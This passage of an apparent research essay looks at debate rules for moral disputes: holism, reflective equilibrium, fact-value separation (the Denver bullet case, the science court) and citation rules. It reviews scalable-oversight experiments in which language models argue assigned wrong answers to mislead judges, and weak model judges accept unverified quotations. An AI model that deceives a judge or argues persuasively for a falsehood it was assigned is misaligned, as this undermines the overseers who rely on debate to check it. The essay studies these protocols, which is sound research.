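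Holism is compatible with checking facts one at a time, but it is an objection to asking someone who sees only one step of a moral argument how far that step supports the verdict. Ought's judges, who rated single steps of arguments about film reviews, would have been badly placed to judge this in a moral argument.

One could try to isolate a feature's contribution by imagining that nothing else in the case mattered. Dancy compares this to judging a footballer's contribution by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

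The most obvious reply is to write the exceptions into the principle. For example, a promise is a reason to do what you promised, unless the act is immoral or someone forced you to promise. Dancy answers that the absence of force only allows the promise to count as a reason, and is not itself a reason to keep it. He also says the list of exceptions has no obvious end. His first point makes little difference to a debate protocol, because a judge can check whether anyone used force either way. The second matters more, because a debater could always avoid losing by adding another exception.

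Philosophers disagree about whether such lists end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes an argument by McKeever and Ridge that people could not become good at judging new cases unless a limited number of considerations mattered and affected one another in regular ways. Critics reply that people gain knowledge in other fields without relying on principles. Garrett Cullity's *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons* discusses a middle position, a weak form of particularism on which some considerations can switch between counting for and against an act, and others can't. If that is right, a protocol could safely have judges assess some moral sub-claims separately, but the debaters would first have to agree on which ones.

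Richard Holton's version of a principle with exceptions would suit a debate better than a long list. He reads "lying is wrong" as saying that if an act is a lie and "that's it", then it is wrong. "That's it" means that no other moral principle, given the facts, overrides this one. A debater who relied on such a principle would have to claim openly that nothing else overrides it, and her opponent could attack the claim by naming something that does. He could then object to an omission, which he can't do when he can only dispute her sub-claims one by one, but he would still have to think of the missing consideration.

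Another remedy is to give the judge the context along with each sub-claim. The judge would then decide whether a high price counts in favour of a scheme when there is one public buyer, the sellers are adults with heavy debts, and doctors provide good care afterwards. This deals with the objection directly, but it takes a lot of work. Ten features that may each be present or absent can combine in 1,024 ways, so a ruling made in one context may be of little use in the next. A judge who needs to know all ten features also has to read most of the case again. If a debater summarises the context instead, she can omit relevant facts, such as the sellers' debts.

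### Adjusting principles and cases to each other

A judge may also accept P and Q, see that they imply a ban, and still feel sure that a ban would be wrong. She can't consistently hold all three views, but logic alone doesn't determine which one she should drop.

The usual answer in moral philosophy is reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as the mutual adjustment of principles and judgements. A person starts from her considered judgements, the ones she makes when she is reasonably well informed, is not frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose. She then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgement clash, she may revise either one. Knight (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium*, gives the example of someone who believes that lying is always wrong but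 meets a case in which a lie seems permissible. She can qualify the principle or change her mind about the case.

Suppose the kidney judge accepts that the state may stop adults from seriously harming themselves, but thinks professional boxing should be legal. She might narrow her principle to permanent harm, but boxing can permanently damage the brain. She might narrow it to harm that people accept because they need the money, but this would cover many boxers, and perhaps the deep-sea diver who earns extra for danger. She could give up the principle, and with it this argument for a ban, or conclude that boxing should be illegal. She may make any choice that removes the conflict.

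In its full form, the method requires a judge to consider every plausible principle, the arguments for and against each, and relevant theories from other fields, like psychology and economics. The encyclopedia calls this impossibly demanding. Debaters could help by bringing up principles and cases she hadn't thought of, but they would choose the ones that suit them. A judge who hears about boxing first may give up Q, while one who first hears about a father wanting to sell both his kidneys may keep Q and start to have doubts about boxing.

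A requirement that Norman Daniels added to the method could serve as a rule of debate. A background theory can support a principle only if it rests on something other than the judgements that already support the principle. Suppose an opponent of kidney sales holds that the body is not a commodity, and defends this principle with a theory of human dignity. If her only ground for the theory is that selling organs seems wrong to her, the theory adds nothing to her case. The other side could ask her what else it explains.

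But coherence doesn't guarantee that her views are correct. Rawls treated even firm convictions, such as the wrongness of religious intolerance, as only provisionally fixed. Two conscientious judges can each make all their views fit together and still disagree about kidney sales. A rule that requires coherence can make a judge reconsider her views, but it can't settle which of these two judges is right.

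### Agreeing on everything except the weights

Two judges can accept the same premises and agree about which side each one helps, yet reach opposite verdicts because they disagree about how much each premise matters. W. D. Ross, a philosopher of the early twentieth century, held that justice always counts in favour of an act, but that a just act may still be wrong for other reasons. Dancy points out that such principles list what counts for and against an act, and people must then work out how it all adds up.

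In an invented example, everyone agrees that for every 100 kidneys a public buyer pays for, 100 patients get off dialysis and ten sellers come to regret a sale they made under pressure of debt. One judge thinks each regretful seller matters as much as five patients, so she subtracts 50 from 100 and approves the scheme. Another thinks each matters as much as 20 patients, so he subtracts 200 and rejects it. Neither has made a factual mistake, and breaking the argument into smaller claims will not make them agree.

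Rules about sub-claims still let a skilled debater concede every premise her opponent proves and then use all her eloquence on how much those premises matter. Making this weighing a separate step, with its own speeches and ruling, will not stop her, but it will at least show whether she won at that step.

Rebuilding a verdict from its parts can also show whether a judge's weights are consistent. In the example, ten patients benefit for each regretful seller. If a judge cares only about these two numbers and approves the scheme, she must think that one regretful seller matters less than ten patients. Suppose she then rejects a paid drug trial in which 20 patients benefit for each volunteer who regrets taking part. She would have to think that one regretful volunteer matters more than 20 patients. If sellers and volunteers count equally, no single weight fits both verdicts.

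When someone points this out, she may change one of her verdicts or name a difference between the cases. She might say that doctors can tell a kidney seller the risks, but nobody knows the risks of a new drug. The other side can test this explanation on a third case, such as a well-paid job cleaning up an unfamiliar chemical. If she doesn't object to the job, she probably has some other reason for rejecting the trial, or no reason at all.

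Philosophers disagree about how much someone must explain when she judges two apparently similar cases differently. A generalist, who thinks that moral judgement depends on principles, may require a principle that separates the cases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a particularist might ask only for a reason, and some would let her say that there must be a difference even if she can't identify it. Debate rules can't allow that answer, because a judge who merely liked one speaker better could give it too.

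A judge who fails the check may not have made a mistake, because the check assumes that she adds up separate amounts. One feature can strengthen or weaken another; debt, for example, may change how much pressure a high price exerts. Many particularists also deny that any formula of finite length leads from the reasons in a case to the verdict. Selim Berker objects that this makes it hard to understand what they mean when they say that a consideration "counts in favour" of an act. If the particularists are right, an odd pair of verdicts is a good reason to question the judge, but it doesn't prove that she went wrong.

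Consistency also doesn't settle the hard cases. If a judge approves a scheme that helps ten patients for each regretful seller and rejects one that helps two, her weight for a seller could be anywhere between two patients and ten. If the debaters disagree about a scheme that helps five, both can truthfully say their answer fits her record. The check can't detect terrible weights either, if they are applied consistently. A judge who gives sellers no weight will approve any scheme that helps even one patient, without ever contradicting herself.

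## Separating factual from moral premises

When a judge weighs ten patients against one regretful kidney seller, the figure of ten is a forecast about surgery, dialysis and household debt that she probably can't make herself. Kidney specialists and economists can help her with the forecast, but they have no special authority on how many patients one regretful seller should outweigh. Several people have therefore proposed that experts settle the facts and that those entitled to decide settle everything else.

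As a rule of debate, the division works like this:

1. The debaters list the premises of their arguments and label each one empirical or normative. If a premise is both, they split it.
2. Disputed empirical premises go to judges who know the subject, and these judges decide on the evidence.
3. Normative premises stay with whoever has the right to decide them, such as a legislature, a jury or the people affected.
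4. Somebody combines the factual findings with the moral judgements to reach a verdict.

The rule is supposed to keep a speech that moves legislators to tears from changing the experts' estimate of how many donors die. It is also supposed to keep the experts from using their standing to decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### Finding the missing premise

The rule is based on a remark by David Hume. In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), he complained that writers on morals move from claims about what is the case to claims about what ought to be the case without explaining the step. Philosophers usually take him to mean that no moral conclusion follows from factual premises alone, so a moral argument needs at least one premise about what is good, owed or permitted.

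Suppose a survey finds that most people who sold a kidney regretted it, and a debater concludes that the law should forbid such sales. Her argument needs another premise, perhaps that the law should forbid any sale most sellers come to regret. If the rules require her to write that premise down, her opponent can ask whether the law should also stop people from selling a family farm. She may then narrow the premise to sales that cause permanent bodily harm, which he can test against other cases. Without that requirement, she might have spent all her time defending the survey, and the judge might never have noticed that she was relying on a moral principle.

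Even in logic, it isn't always easy to label a statement as factual or moral. In 1960 the philosopher Arthur Prior pointed out a difficulty with statements that mix the two. Let F be "sellers suffer lasting harm" and M be "the state should ban sales". If F is true, then "F or M" is also true. If "F or M" counts as moral, a moral statement has followed from a factual one. If it counts as factual, then "F or M" and another factual statement, "not F", together imply M, so a moral statement has still followed from factual ones.

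People don't argue about kidney sales this way, and philosophers have reworded Hume's claim to avoid the puzzle. But debaters do use statements that combine factual and moral content, such as "the state should ban sales if they harm sellers". A workable test is to call a premise normative if two people could agree on all the facts and still disagree about it. The statement about harm is normative by this test, although it contains a factual condition.

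### Police bullets in Denver

The best-known attempt to carry out the whole procedure began with a dispute in 1974 over whether the Denver police should use hollow-point bullets, which expand when they hit the body. The police said their existing bullets did not reliably stop an attacker. Opponents said hollow points caused terrible wounds, and they drafted the *Ordinance to Prohibit the use of hollow-pointed ammunition by Denver Police* (1974). Other cities were having similar arguments. According to the National Institute of Law Enforcement and Criminal Justice's *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, the institute had already funded a study in 1973 of what police bullets do to the people they hit.

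The psychologists Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman described their work for the city in *Science, Values, and Human Judgment*, published in *Science* in 1976. They thought the usual contest between each side's chosen experts was a bad way to use science. Instead they broke the choice of a bullet into three dimensions: how effectively it stops a person, how severely it injures them, and how much it threatens bystanders. Officials and residents judged hypothetical bullets that differed on these dimensions, which showed how much weight each person gave to each. Ballistics and medical experts rated real bullets on the same dimensions, without saying which one the police should carry. The score of a bullet was

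S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃,

where the x's are the experts' ratings and the w's are the weights.

This invented example uses ratings from 0 to 100, where higher is always better. The police put 60 per cent of the weight on stopping power, and their critics put 60 per cent on mildness of injury. Both divide the remaining 40 per cent equally.

| | Stopping power | Mildness of injury | Safety of bystanders | Score, equal weights | Score, police weights | Score, critics' weights |
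|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current bullet | 30 | 50 | 60 | 46.7 | 40 | 48 |
| Hollow point | 70 | 20 | 60 | 50 | 58 | 38 |
| Third bullet | 50 | 55 | 65 | 56.7 | 54 | 56 |

If the city considers only the current bullet and the hollow point, the police and their critics disagree. The third bullet is better than the current one on every dimension, so both sides should prefer it to the current one, however they weigh the dimensions. The police would still prefer the hollow point to the third bullet, and no expert rating can show that they are wrong.

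The Denver calculation gave the three dimensions equal weight. The bullet with the best score stopped people more effectively than the one officers already carried and was less likely to injure them seriously. The city council accepted it, and the police adopted it. Both camps had argued as if better stopping power had to mean worse wounds, but the experts' ratings showed that it didn't. The method succeeded, but the case was unusually lucky because one option was better than the old one by both sides' standards, so people could agree on it without agreeing about the weights. There may be no such option in the dispute over paying kidney sellers.

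The method also depends heavily on the list of dimensions. A Midwestern police department that considered hollow points also discussed how they would affect relations between the police and the public. Suppose Denver had added public trust as a fourth dimension, and the current bullet scored 80 on it, the hollow point 10 and the third bullet 20. With four equal weights, the current bullet would win with 55 points against 47.5 for the third bullet. The city would have reached a different decision without any change or error in the experts' ratings on the original three dimensions.

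Weighting the dimensions equally is also a moral position, because it makes a given difference in injury count exactly as much as the same difference in stopping power. The formula also assumes that the dimensions can be added together. People who think one consideration can change how much another matters would dispute that.

Hammond continued to defend the separation. In *Making Better use of Scientific Knowledge*, he and his co-authors argued that people fail to separate truth from justice because they don't deal explicitly with uncertainty in scientific judgements, and that this wastes knowledge and causes needless disputes.

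### The science court

Arthur Kantrowitz, who ran an industrial research laboratory, kept the contest between experts but tried to confine it to facts. In 1967 he proposed an Institution for Scientific Judgment, later known as the science court, and a presidential task force took up the idea in 1976. *Science Court Experiment* explains that the court would neither decide nor recommend what the government should do. Expert advocates would present each side's factual case to scientifically trained judges with no involvement in the field, and something like cross-examination would expose weak claims.

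Before the hearing, a referee would collect factual statements from both sides. Unchallenged statements would be accepted, and the judges would give an opinion only on the rest. The judges would come from neighbouring disciplines, so that they could follow the evidence without having taken part in the dispute. Their report would have no legal force. Politicians would read it and then decide themselves.

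The science court came closest to being held in Minnesota, where farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line. Governor Rudy Perpich proposed one in 1977, and officials of the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation said they were willing to pay for it. Perpich and the utilities wanted the court to consider only health and safety. The farmers also wanted it to consider whether the line was needed, whether it could take another route, how it would affect farming, and whether the utilities should be able to take land by compulsory purchase, and they wanted the governor, rather than scientists, to judge. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and the court never sat.

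A court limited to health would have let the farmers win only by showing that the power line was dangerous, but many of them objected to it for other reasons. Such a court would also have excluded some largely factual questions, such as whether a region needs another line, which depends mostly on demand for electricity. If the judges had found no danger, people might have concluded that the farmers had no case. Saying that the farmers failed to understand the difference between facts and values would therefore be too simple.

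The task force had also recommended trial runs at a few regulatory agencies. A more modest proposal, published by the Cato Institute, reported no known case of an agency acting on this. It suggested that officials choose the important technical questions and have experts, rather than lawyers, cross-examine other experts. More recently, Sevier's *Redesigning the Science Court* said that science-court proposals had become exceedingly unpopular, possibly because their architects had designed the court badly.

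### Getting opponents to state facts fairly

Everything in a science court depends on the referee, who has to persuade hostile experts to write down claims that somebody could test. The sociologist Allan Mazur tried this himself and described the result in 1979 with the two scientists on one side of the dispute. A later version of their article, by Mazur with Marino and Becker, in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, also explains how a debater can present a factual claim so that it's almost impossible to refute:

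- Someone says that apple juice is harmful at five gallons a year. To reject this, judges would need evidence about every kind of illness, so their report will fall short of clearing apple juice and may make people suspicious of it.
- An opponent of supersonic aircraft says that their exhaust would reduce ozone by "up to 20 percent". Any reduction at all, however small, would make this true.
- A debater says that a population exposed to radiation will have "significantly" more cancers. If the probability of a difference this large arising by chance is 6 per cent, the claim fails the conventional 5 per cent test, although the result still suggests that radiation is harmful.

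Mazur's test case was a dispute about power lines in New York State. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at a veterans' hospital in Syracuse, had argued at public hearings that the lines' electric and magnetic fields might be dangerous. Mazur wrote to them and to four experts who thought the fields were safe, and asked them to help list the disputed facts. Only the two critics wrote lists. In their first one, they claimed that such fields can cause biological effects in people, that the fields from these lines probably will, and that nobody can show any such effect to be harmless.

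The experts on the other side replied that these claims were vague and untestable. "Biological effects" could mean almost anything, "likely" had no agreed meaning, and refuting the last claim would require proving that no hazard existed. The critics then wrote a second list, predicting that people exposed to a particular type of line for as little as five years would differ from unexposed people in growth, stress, heart and nervous system function, and behaviour. They gave examples of how to measure each, so a researcher could test the predictions by comparing the two groups.

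One of the four experts still found the new list almost impossible to judge, because the critics could always add another measurement if the ones they named showed nothing. Two others thought it was specific enough to disagree with, and the fourth did not comment. The exchange also corrected the critics' belief that one of their opponents thought biological effects were impossible, since he told Mazur he did not think that. The two sides had argued for about three years with almost no direct contact.

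Mazur, Marino and Becker consider this separation largely successful, but it was a single exchange of letters, and Mazur himself judged the result. The process stopped there because the experts who thought the lines were safe refused to debate the list they had helped to improve. One objected to adversarial procedure in science, and another feared that a hearing would give Marino's arguments undeserved credit. They had more to lose than to gain from a hearing, because established bodies already agreed with them. A rule that sends factual claims to a hearing therefore needs someone, such as a court or a debate organiser, who can make both sides attend.

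The three writers expect a factual finding to influence members of the public who have not yet taken sides, but they don't think it would change the minds of people who are already fighting. A judge in a moral debate should be in roughly the same position as the undecided public.

### Does debate improve the factual half?

Even when experts argue the facts, a judge may believe whichever expert suits her politics. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested this on 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about the pandemic and half with sceptical ones, using 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific articles. Each participant first judged a claim true or false and rated their confidence. They then either watched two copies of a language model argue opposite sides for three rounds, or consulted one copy that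 argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time. In both versions, participants could ask questions and the models had reference sources to cite.

Participants were right 70.1 per cent of the time after a debate and 60.0 per cent of the time after a consultancy. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right before consultancy | Right after consultancy |
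|---|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points among both sceptics and participants with mainstream views. Most of its advantage over consultancy came from the mainstream group, who did worse after consultancy, in which they talked to a single adviser. Sceptics ended 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but this difference was not statistically significant. They had also started slightly lower in the consultancy sessions, so debate improved their accuracy by only 2 points more than consultancy did.

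A single adviser can mislead people, which is a good reason not to let one expert settle the empirical premises of a moral debate. When participants began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one, only about half still had the right answer at the end. Consultancy also made people's confidence a poor guide to whether they were right. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the truth, where lower is better. It was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always said "50 per cent" would score 0.25, which is better than participants did after consultancy and only slightly worse than they did after debate.

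The study is less informative about judges who badly want a claim to be false. Before hearing any argument, sceptics were right almost as often as people with mainstream views, so the two groups can't have disagreed very sharply about these claims. One claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. A person who strongly favours masks might wrongly reject it, and a sceptic might accept it for a poor reason. A harder test would use claims that one group had strong political reasons to deny.

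The debaters were equally skilled, since both were copies of the same model. Rahman and colleagues tested what happened when the debaters knew something about the judge, using language models that imitated the participants as judges. These judges were right 78.5 per cent of the time when the debaters knew their profile and 77.3 per cent when they didn't, so the knowledge did no apparent harm, but nobody had trained the debaters to exploit it. The researchers also tested climate claims, with only language models as judges. Every claim in the study had a known answer, unlike many empirical premises in moral debates, and no participant had to decide what anyone ought to do about masks or emissions.

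### Words that resist splitting

The procedure requires debaters to split any premise that is both factual and moral, but some philosophers doubt that this is always possible. Bernard Williams made widely known the idea of thick terms, which describe and evaluate at once, as "cruel" does. Hilary Putnam used such terms to attack the sharp division between facts and values. On this view, a person who doesn't see the point of condemning cruelty could learn a list of cruel acts but wouldn't know whether a new kind of act belonged on it. If so, no neutral description covers the same acts as "cruel", and debaters can't separate out a purely descriptive claim for an expert to assess.

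The philosopher Ernest Nagel held that scientists could avoid the problem by only characterising things, which means saying whether they meet a standard without judging the standard itself. A doctor can report that an animal is anaemic without deploring it. Thacher (2014), in *Perils of Value Neutrality*, replies that this may be possible but still a mistake. Medical researchers who defined anaemia so arbitrarily that the term no longer referred to a condition worth preventing would be doing bad research. He cites the sociologist Philip Selznick's complaint that researchers who wanted to be objective had replaced the concept of friendship with counts of who chose whom, and so learned little about the quality of the relationships.

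The same thing could happen to the term "exploitation" in the kidney debate. The organisers might ask economists whether sellers get less than half of what the health service saves on dialysis. If the economists said no, a debater could announce that experts had found no exploitation. But that finding wouldn't address the objection of an opponent who thinks exploitation means taking advantage of someone's desperation. The organisers would have decided part of the moral question by choosing the neutral definition, before the legislature saw it.

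Mazur, Marino and Becker argue that a value does no harm in a factual statement if all sides share it. "Kidney failure", for example, may imply that the condition is bad, but nobody in the debate disagrees. Organisers could test a doubtful word such as "exploitative" by asking supporters and opponents of kidney sales to apply it to the same twenty cases. If they agree on which cases it fits, experts can use the word without favouring either side. If they disagree, the word should be left to the people who decide the moral premises, who should also get a plain description of what happens to sellers. This test doesn't refute Williams or Putnam, because the two sides may agree only because they share the relevant values, but that agreement is enough for a debate.

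### How much evidence is enough

Even a factual question can require a moral decision if the experts have to answer yes or no. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists never have conclusive evidence for a hypothesis, so they must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept it, and this depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, a problem philosophers call inductive risk. People should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

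A little arithmetic shows how it could affect the kidney debate. Suppose experts think the probability that selling a kidney does no lasting damage to health is p. If they call it safe and it isn't, the cost is L. If they call it unsafe when it's safe, the cost is K. The expected cost of saying "safe" is (1 − p)L, and that of saying "unsafe" is pK, so they should say "safe" only if

p > L / (L + K).

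If wrongly calling something safe is as bad as wrongly calling it unsafe, experts need to be more than 50 per cent confident that it is safe before they say so. If wrongly calling it safe is nine times as bad, they need to be more than 90 per cent confident. Experts who are 80 per cent confident would therefore report "safe" in the first case and "unsafe" in the second, on the same evidence. A legislator who reads only the word "unsafe" can't tell whether it reflects the evidence or the experts' opinion of how bad each mistake would be.

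Richard Jeffrey replied a few years after Rudner that scientists can report the probability and let others decide what to do. This is good advice for a debate. The Denver experts did something similar when they rated bullets instead of approving or rejecting them. Rudner's answer was that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 per cent has still accepted that 80 per cent is the right figure.

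Heather Douglas, who revived the argument around 2000, added that judgements of this kind come up long before anyone states a probability. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which contained tumours. Counting the borderline slides as tumours makes the chemical being tested look more dangerous than leaving them out. Someone who sees only the final figure can't undo those choices. *Managing value‐laden judgements in regulatory science and risk assessment* lists other such judgements, including how to design a study, analyse the data and describe the results.

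Douglas allows values to affect how much evidence scientists demand, but not to count as evidence, so scientists may not believe something just because they would like it to be true. Critics doubt that she keeps these two roles separate. *The Myth of Objective Scientists*, a review in *Issues in Science and Technology*, says she routinely conflates scientific and political judgements. Another dispute concerns the difference between believing a hypothesis and accepting it as a basis for policy. Douglas and Kevin Elliott think that values may affect acceptance as long as scientists are open about it. *Rebuttal to Douglas and Elliott* uses the distinction to explain how value-laden science ends up biased. For example, if a panel reports "unsafe" to be careful, the public may well think that it found a danger.

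*Science, Policy, and the Transparency of Values* recommends that scientists say as openly as they can how values may have influenced their judgement. A debate protocol could go a little further and require experts to give a range, such as 70 per cent if they counted every borderline case as harm and 88 per cent if they counted none. A legislator who would act the same way at both figures can ignore the disagreement over borderline cases. Otherwise, the legislator knows to ask which of those cases should count as harm.

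### When facts follow values

People may also choose their facts to suit their morals. The legal scholars Braman and Kahan argue in *More Statistics, Less Persuasion* that Americans' beliefs about the risks of guns depend on their cultural outlook. Some worry mainly about being shot, others about being unable to defend themselves, and each group finds the statistics about its own fear more convincing. If they are right, a debate on guns that began by trying to settle the facts would still be a moral dispute.

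Experts are divided too. RAND's *The Magnitude and Sources of Disagreement Among Gun Policy Experts* surveyed experts about 15 gun policies and found two camps, one favouring permissive laws and the other restrictive ones. The camps seemed to agree on what gun policy should achieve but disagreed sharply about what the policies would do. The report concluded that more and stronger evidence was needed to bring them together.

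If the experts share their objectives, their dispute is factual and better studies could shrink it. But the two camps also differed about which advocacy groups were closest to their own views. An expert may have joined a side because of the evidence, or may interpret the evidence as her side does, and a survey can't easily distinguish the two. In the kidney debate, it would be suspicious if every economist who found kidney sales degrading also predicted that they would fail to increase the supply. Those predictions could all be correct, but a panel made up only of such economists would bring a moral view into its factual finding.

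Organisers can choose experts from both camps and have them argue in front of judges from a neighbouring field, as Kantrowitz wanted. Rahman and colleagues' results give some reason to expect that this works better than asking one expert. Organisers can also ask each expert beforehand what evidence would change their forecast. An economist who thinks payment will drive away donors should be able to say how large a rise in donations would prove her wrong.

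### Who chooses the questions

A skilled debater can exploit the choice between labelling a premise factual and labelling it moral. "Payment puts pressure on poor people" can be treated as factual and sent to economists, who will report how many sellers were in debt. It can also be treated as moral and left to legislators, who may respond to how a seller's situation feels. A clever opponent of sale will call it factual if the figures support her and moral if they don't. A neutral referee could do the labelling, but would then have considerable influence over the result and would need to publish reasons.

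Debaters have even more room to sway the outcome when they choose which facts to investigate. *Inserting the Public into Science* (2005) describes a common view that scientists should keep their values out of research except when they choose problems and apply results. In a moral debate, the choice of problem can decide the verdict. Without having to persuade the experts of anything, a debater who picks the questions gains the same advantage as one who writes the sub-claims, even if the experts answer every question correctly.

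Giving each side the same number of questions would help a little. Letting legislators send the experts new questions after reading the first answers would also help, although the debaters would then compete to suggest them. To measure the remaining advantage of skill, a researcher could run a skill-swap test with a fixed file of expert answers. A talented advocate would choose ten questions from the file for one side and a beginner would choose ten for the other, then they would switch sides. If the verdicts followed the talented advocate, this would suggest that skill in choosing questions can sway judges even when every statement they see is true. No such experiment seems to have been published.

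Some harms are also harder to count. Hospitals record who died waiting for a kidney, but nobody keeps a register of people who refused to sell one and then lost their homes. If the organisers admit only factual claims backed by figures, Rippon's argument about pressure on those who refuse will look like the one without evidence, even if the pressure is real.

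## Requiring citations and quotations

Organisers who don't want to shut out harms that nobody has counted can drop the demand for figures and accept a source of any kind, such as a survey, a court record or an interview with a seller. A rule about sources can mean any of three things:

- A factual claim needs a source.
- A quotation must be genuine.
- The source must support the claim.

Suppose a report on kidney sellers contains the sentence "It would be wrong to conclude that most sellers regret the operation." An opponent of sales names the report and tells the judge that most sellers regret the operation. She has obeyed the first rule, and if she puts "most sellers regret the operation" in quotation marks, she has also obeyed the second, because those words appear in the report in that order. She has broken only the third rule.

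Software can easily check whether a quotation appears in its source. In the debates about stories that Khan and colleagues ran, a program removed punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, then searched the story for the quotation. It marked the quotation as verified if it found a match and as unverified otherwise. This stops debaters from inventing text but does little to stop them from misusing real text. Because the program ignored punctuation, a debater could even have quoted a character's question, "You trust him?", as the statement "You trust him." and had it marked as verified.

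To enforce the third rule, a checker has to understand both the source and the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) describes a system in which language models judge whether the sources that AI research tools cite are relevant and support the tools' claims. Its designers used human reviewers to calibrate the models because such judges have known biases. This caution seems justified, since *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) mentions a study by Qian and colleagues in which models checking citations accepted claims that the passage did not support. Better models may catch more of the obvious mismatches. But if a debater cites interviews with 50 sellers in one city for a claim about sellers in general, whether the source supports the claim is partly a matter of judgement, and the two sides may have good reasons to disagree.

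### Debates about a story the judge can't read

Most of the evidence on quotation rules comes from debates over reading questions about science-fiction stories that the judge doesn't know.

The earliest of these experiments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid 14 writers to argue for a right or wrong answer to a question about a story, using up to 500 characters and one to three supporting excerpts. The 194 judges had 90 seconds to look at the story. Sometimes they saw it alone, sometimes with both sides' excerpts, and sometimes with the excerpts and the arguments. The excerpts made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Judges who said they had read the excerpts did better than those who had not, but there was no such difference for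 the arguments.

A second experiment, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added rebuttals and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each judgement. The judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2 per cent of the time with excerpts, arguments and rebuttals, which is not a significant difference. In one of the stories they judged, an alien ship carries off a group of people, and the ship's machine says its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged. A writer who had to defend the wrong answer quoted this accurately as a sign that the masters were bounty hunters, who would want their captives unharmed, although the story never mentions bounty hunters.

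Debate first beat consultancy, by ten percentage points, when Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge. In consultancy, the judge hears from only one adviser. A debater could write 750 characters in each turn, of which up to 250 could be quotations that the software verified and highlighted in yellow. Before deciding, judges saw an average of 3.5 per cent of the story in debates and 5.8 per cent in consultancies. Although consultants showed judges more verified text, those defending a wrong answer still deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. Michael and colleagues suggest that a claim in a debate gains credibility when an informed opponent fails to refute it, so debaters need fewer quotations to be believed.

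The same experiment with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters found no benefit, with 78 per cent accuracy after debates and 80 after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted much less than people did, and about a third of what it quoted in debates it had already quoted before. Khan and colleagues had more success with language models a few months later, after selecting the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each speech:

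| | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Model judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Both consultants and debaters had to use the quotation checker, so the table doesn't isolate the checker's effect. Khan and colleagues tested quotation separately, but only with a language model as the judge. Debaters could use only quotations in one version, only arguments in another, and both in a third. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Their explanation is that a debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily without quotations, and that prose of any kind helps that debater. The first Parrish experiment suggests something similar for people, since its judges gained from the excerpts but not from the prose.

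However, neither experiment isolates the effect of requiring genuine quotations, because neither included a group of debaters who could quote without a check. Khan and colleagues' model judges also sometimes accepted quotations that the checker had marked as unverified, despite instructions not to.

Skill in choosing evidence still mattered. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, poor choice of quotations by the debater with the right answer contributed to 67 per cent of the wrong verdicts that human judges reached after a debate. In 26 per cent, the right answer was hard to demonstrate by quotation at all. The checker therefore does not remove the advantage of an advocate who knows where to look in the text.

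### When there is no hidden text

A judge who can't read the story and has no adviser is close to guessing. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025) points out that this makes the comparison too easy, because a debate also supplies information that the unaided judge never gets. The rise from 60 to 88 per cent may mostly show that people answer questions about a story better after seeing the relevant parts of it.

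Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this on nine tasks with language models as judges. In three tasks, the debaters could quote from an article that the judge could not see. Judges generally did better after a debate than when answering alone, but they did best when given the article. In the other tasks, which included mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the judge had the same material as the debaters. Judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but those weaker than the debaters did little or no better after a debate than alone, and a judge as strong as the debaters did worse.

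Somewhat more encouragingly, Elasky and colleagues found in 2026 that a critic could help a judge that could see the whole problem, but only in the model pairs where the judge tested the critic's objections. In the other pairs, the judge tended to summarise an objection as if it were testimony, and checked less than it had without a critic.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about ten little-known scientific and technological developments. The debaters had no hidden text to reveal. About half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent after a debate, but fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent after a consultancy, a drop that could easily be due to chance. Models acting as judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved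 from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent in one setting, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that drop could also be due to chance.

Debate can therefore help people even when it doesn't give them access to a hidden text. But 57.6 per cent is only a little better than a coin toss, and far below the 88 per cent in Khan and colleagues' experiment, where quotations could settle the question. A debate about kidney sales is more like the harder case, because debaters can quote surveys and hospital records on what happens to sellers, but no quotation can settle whether a country should let them sell.

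### References that persuade unread

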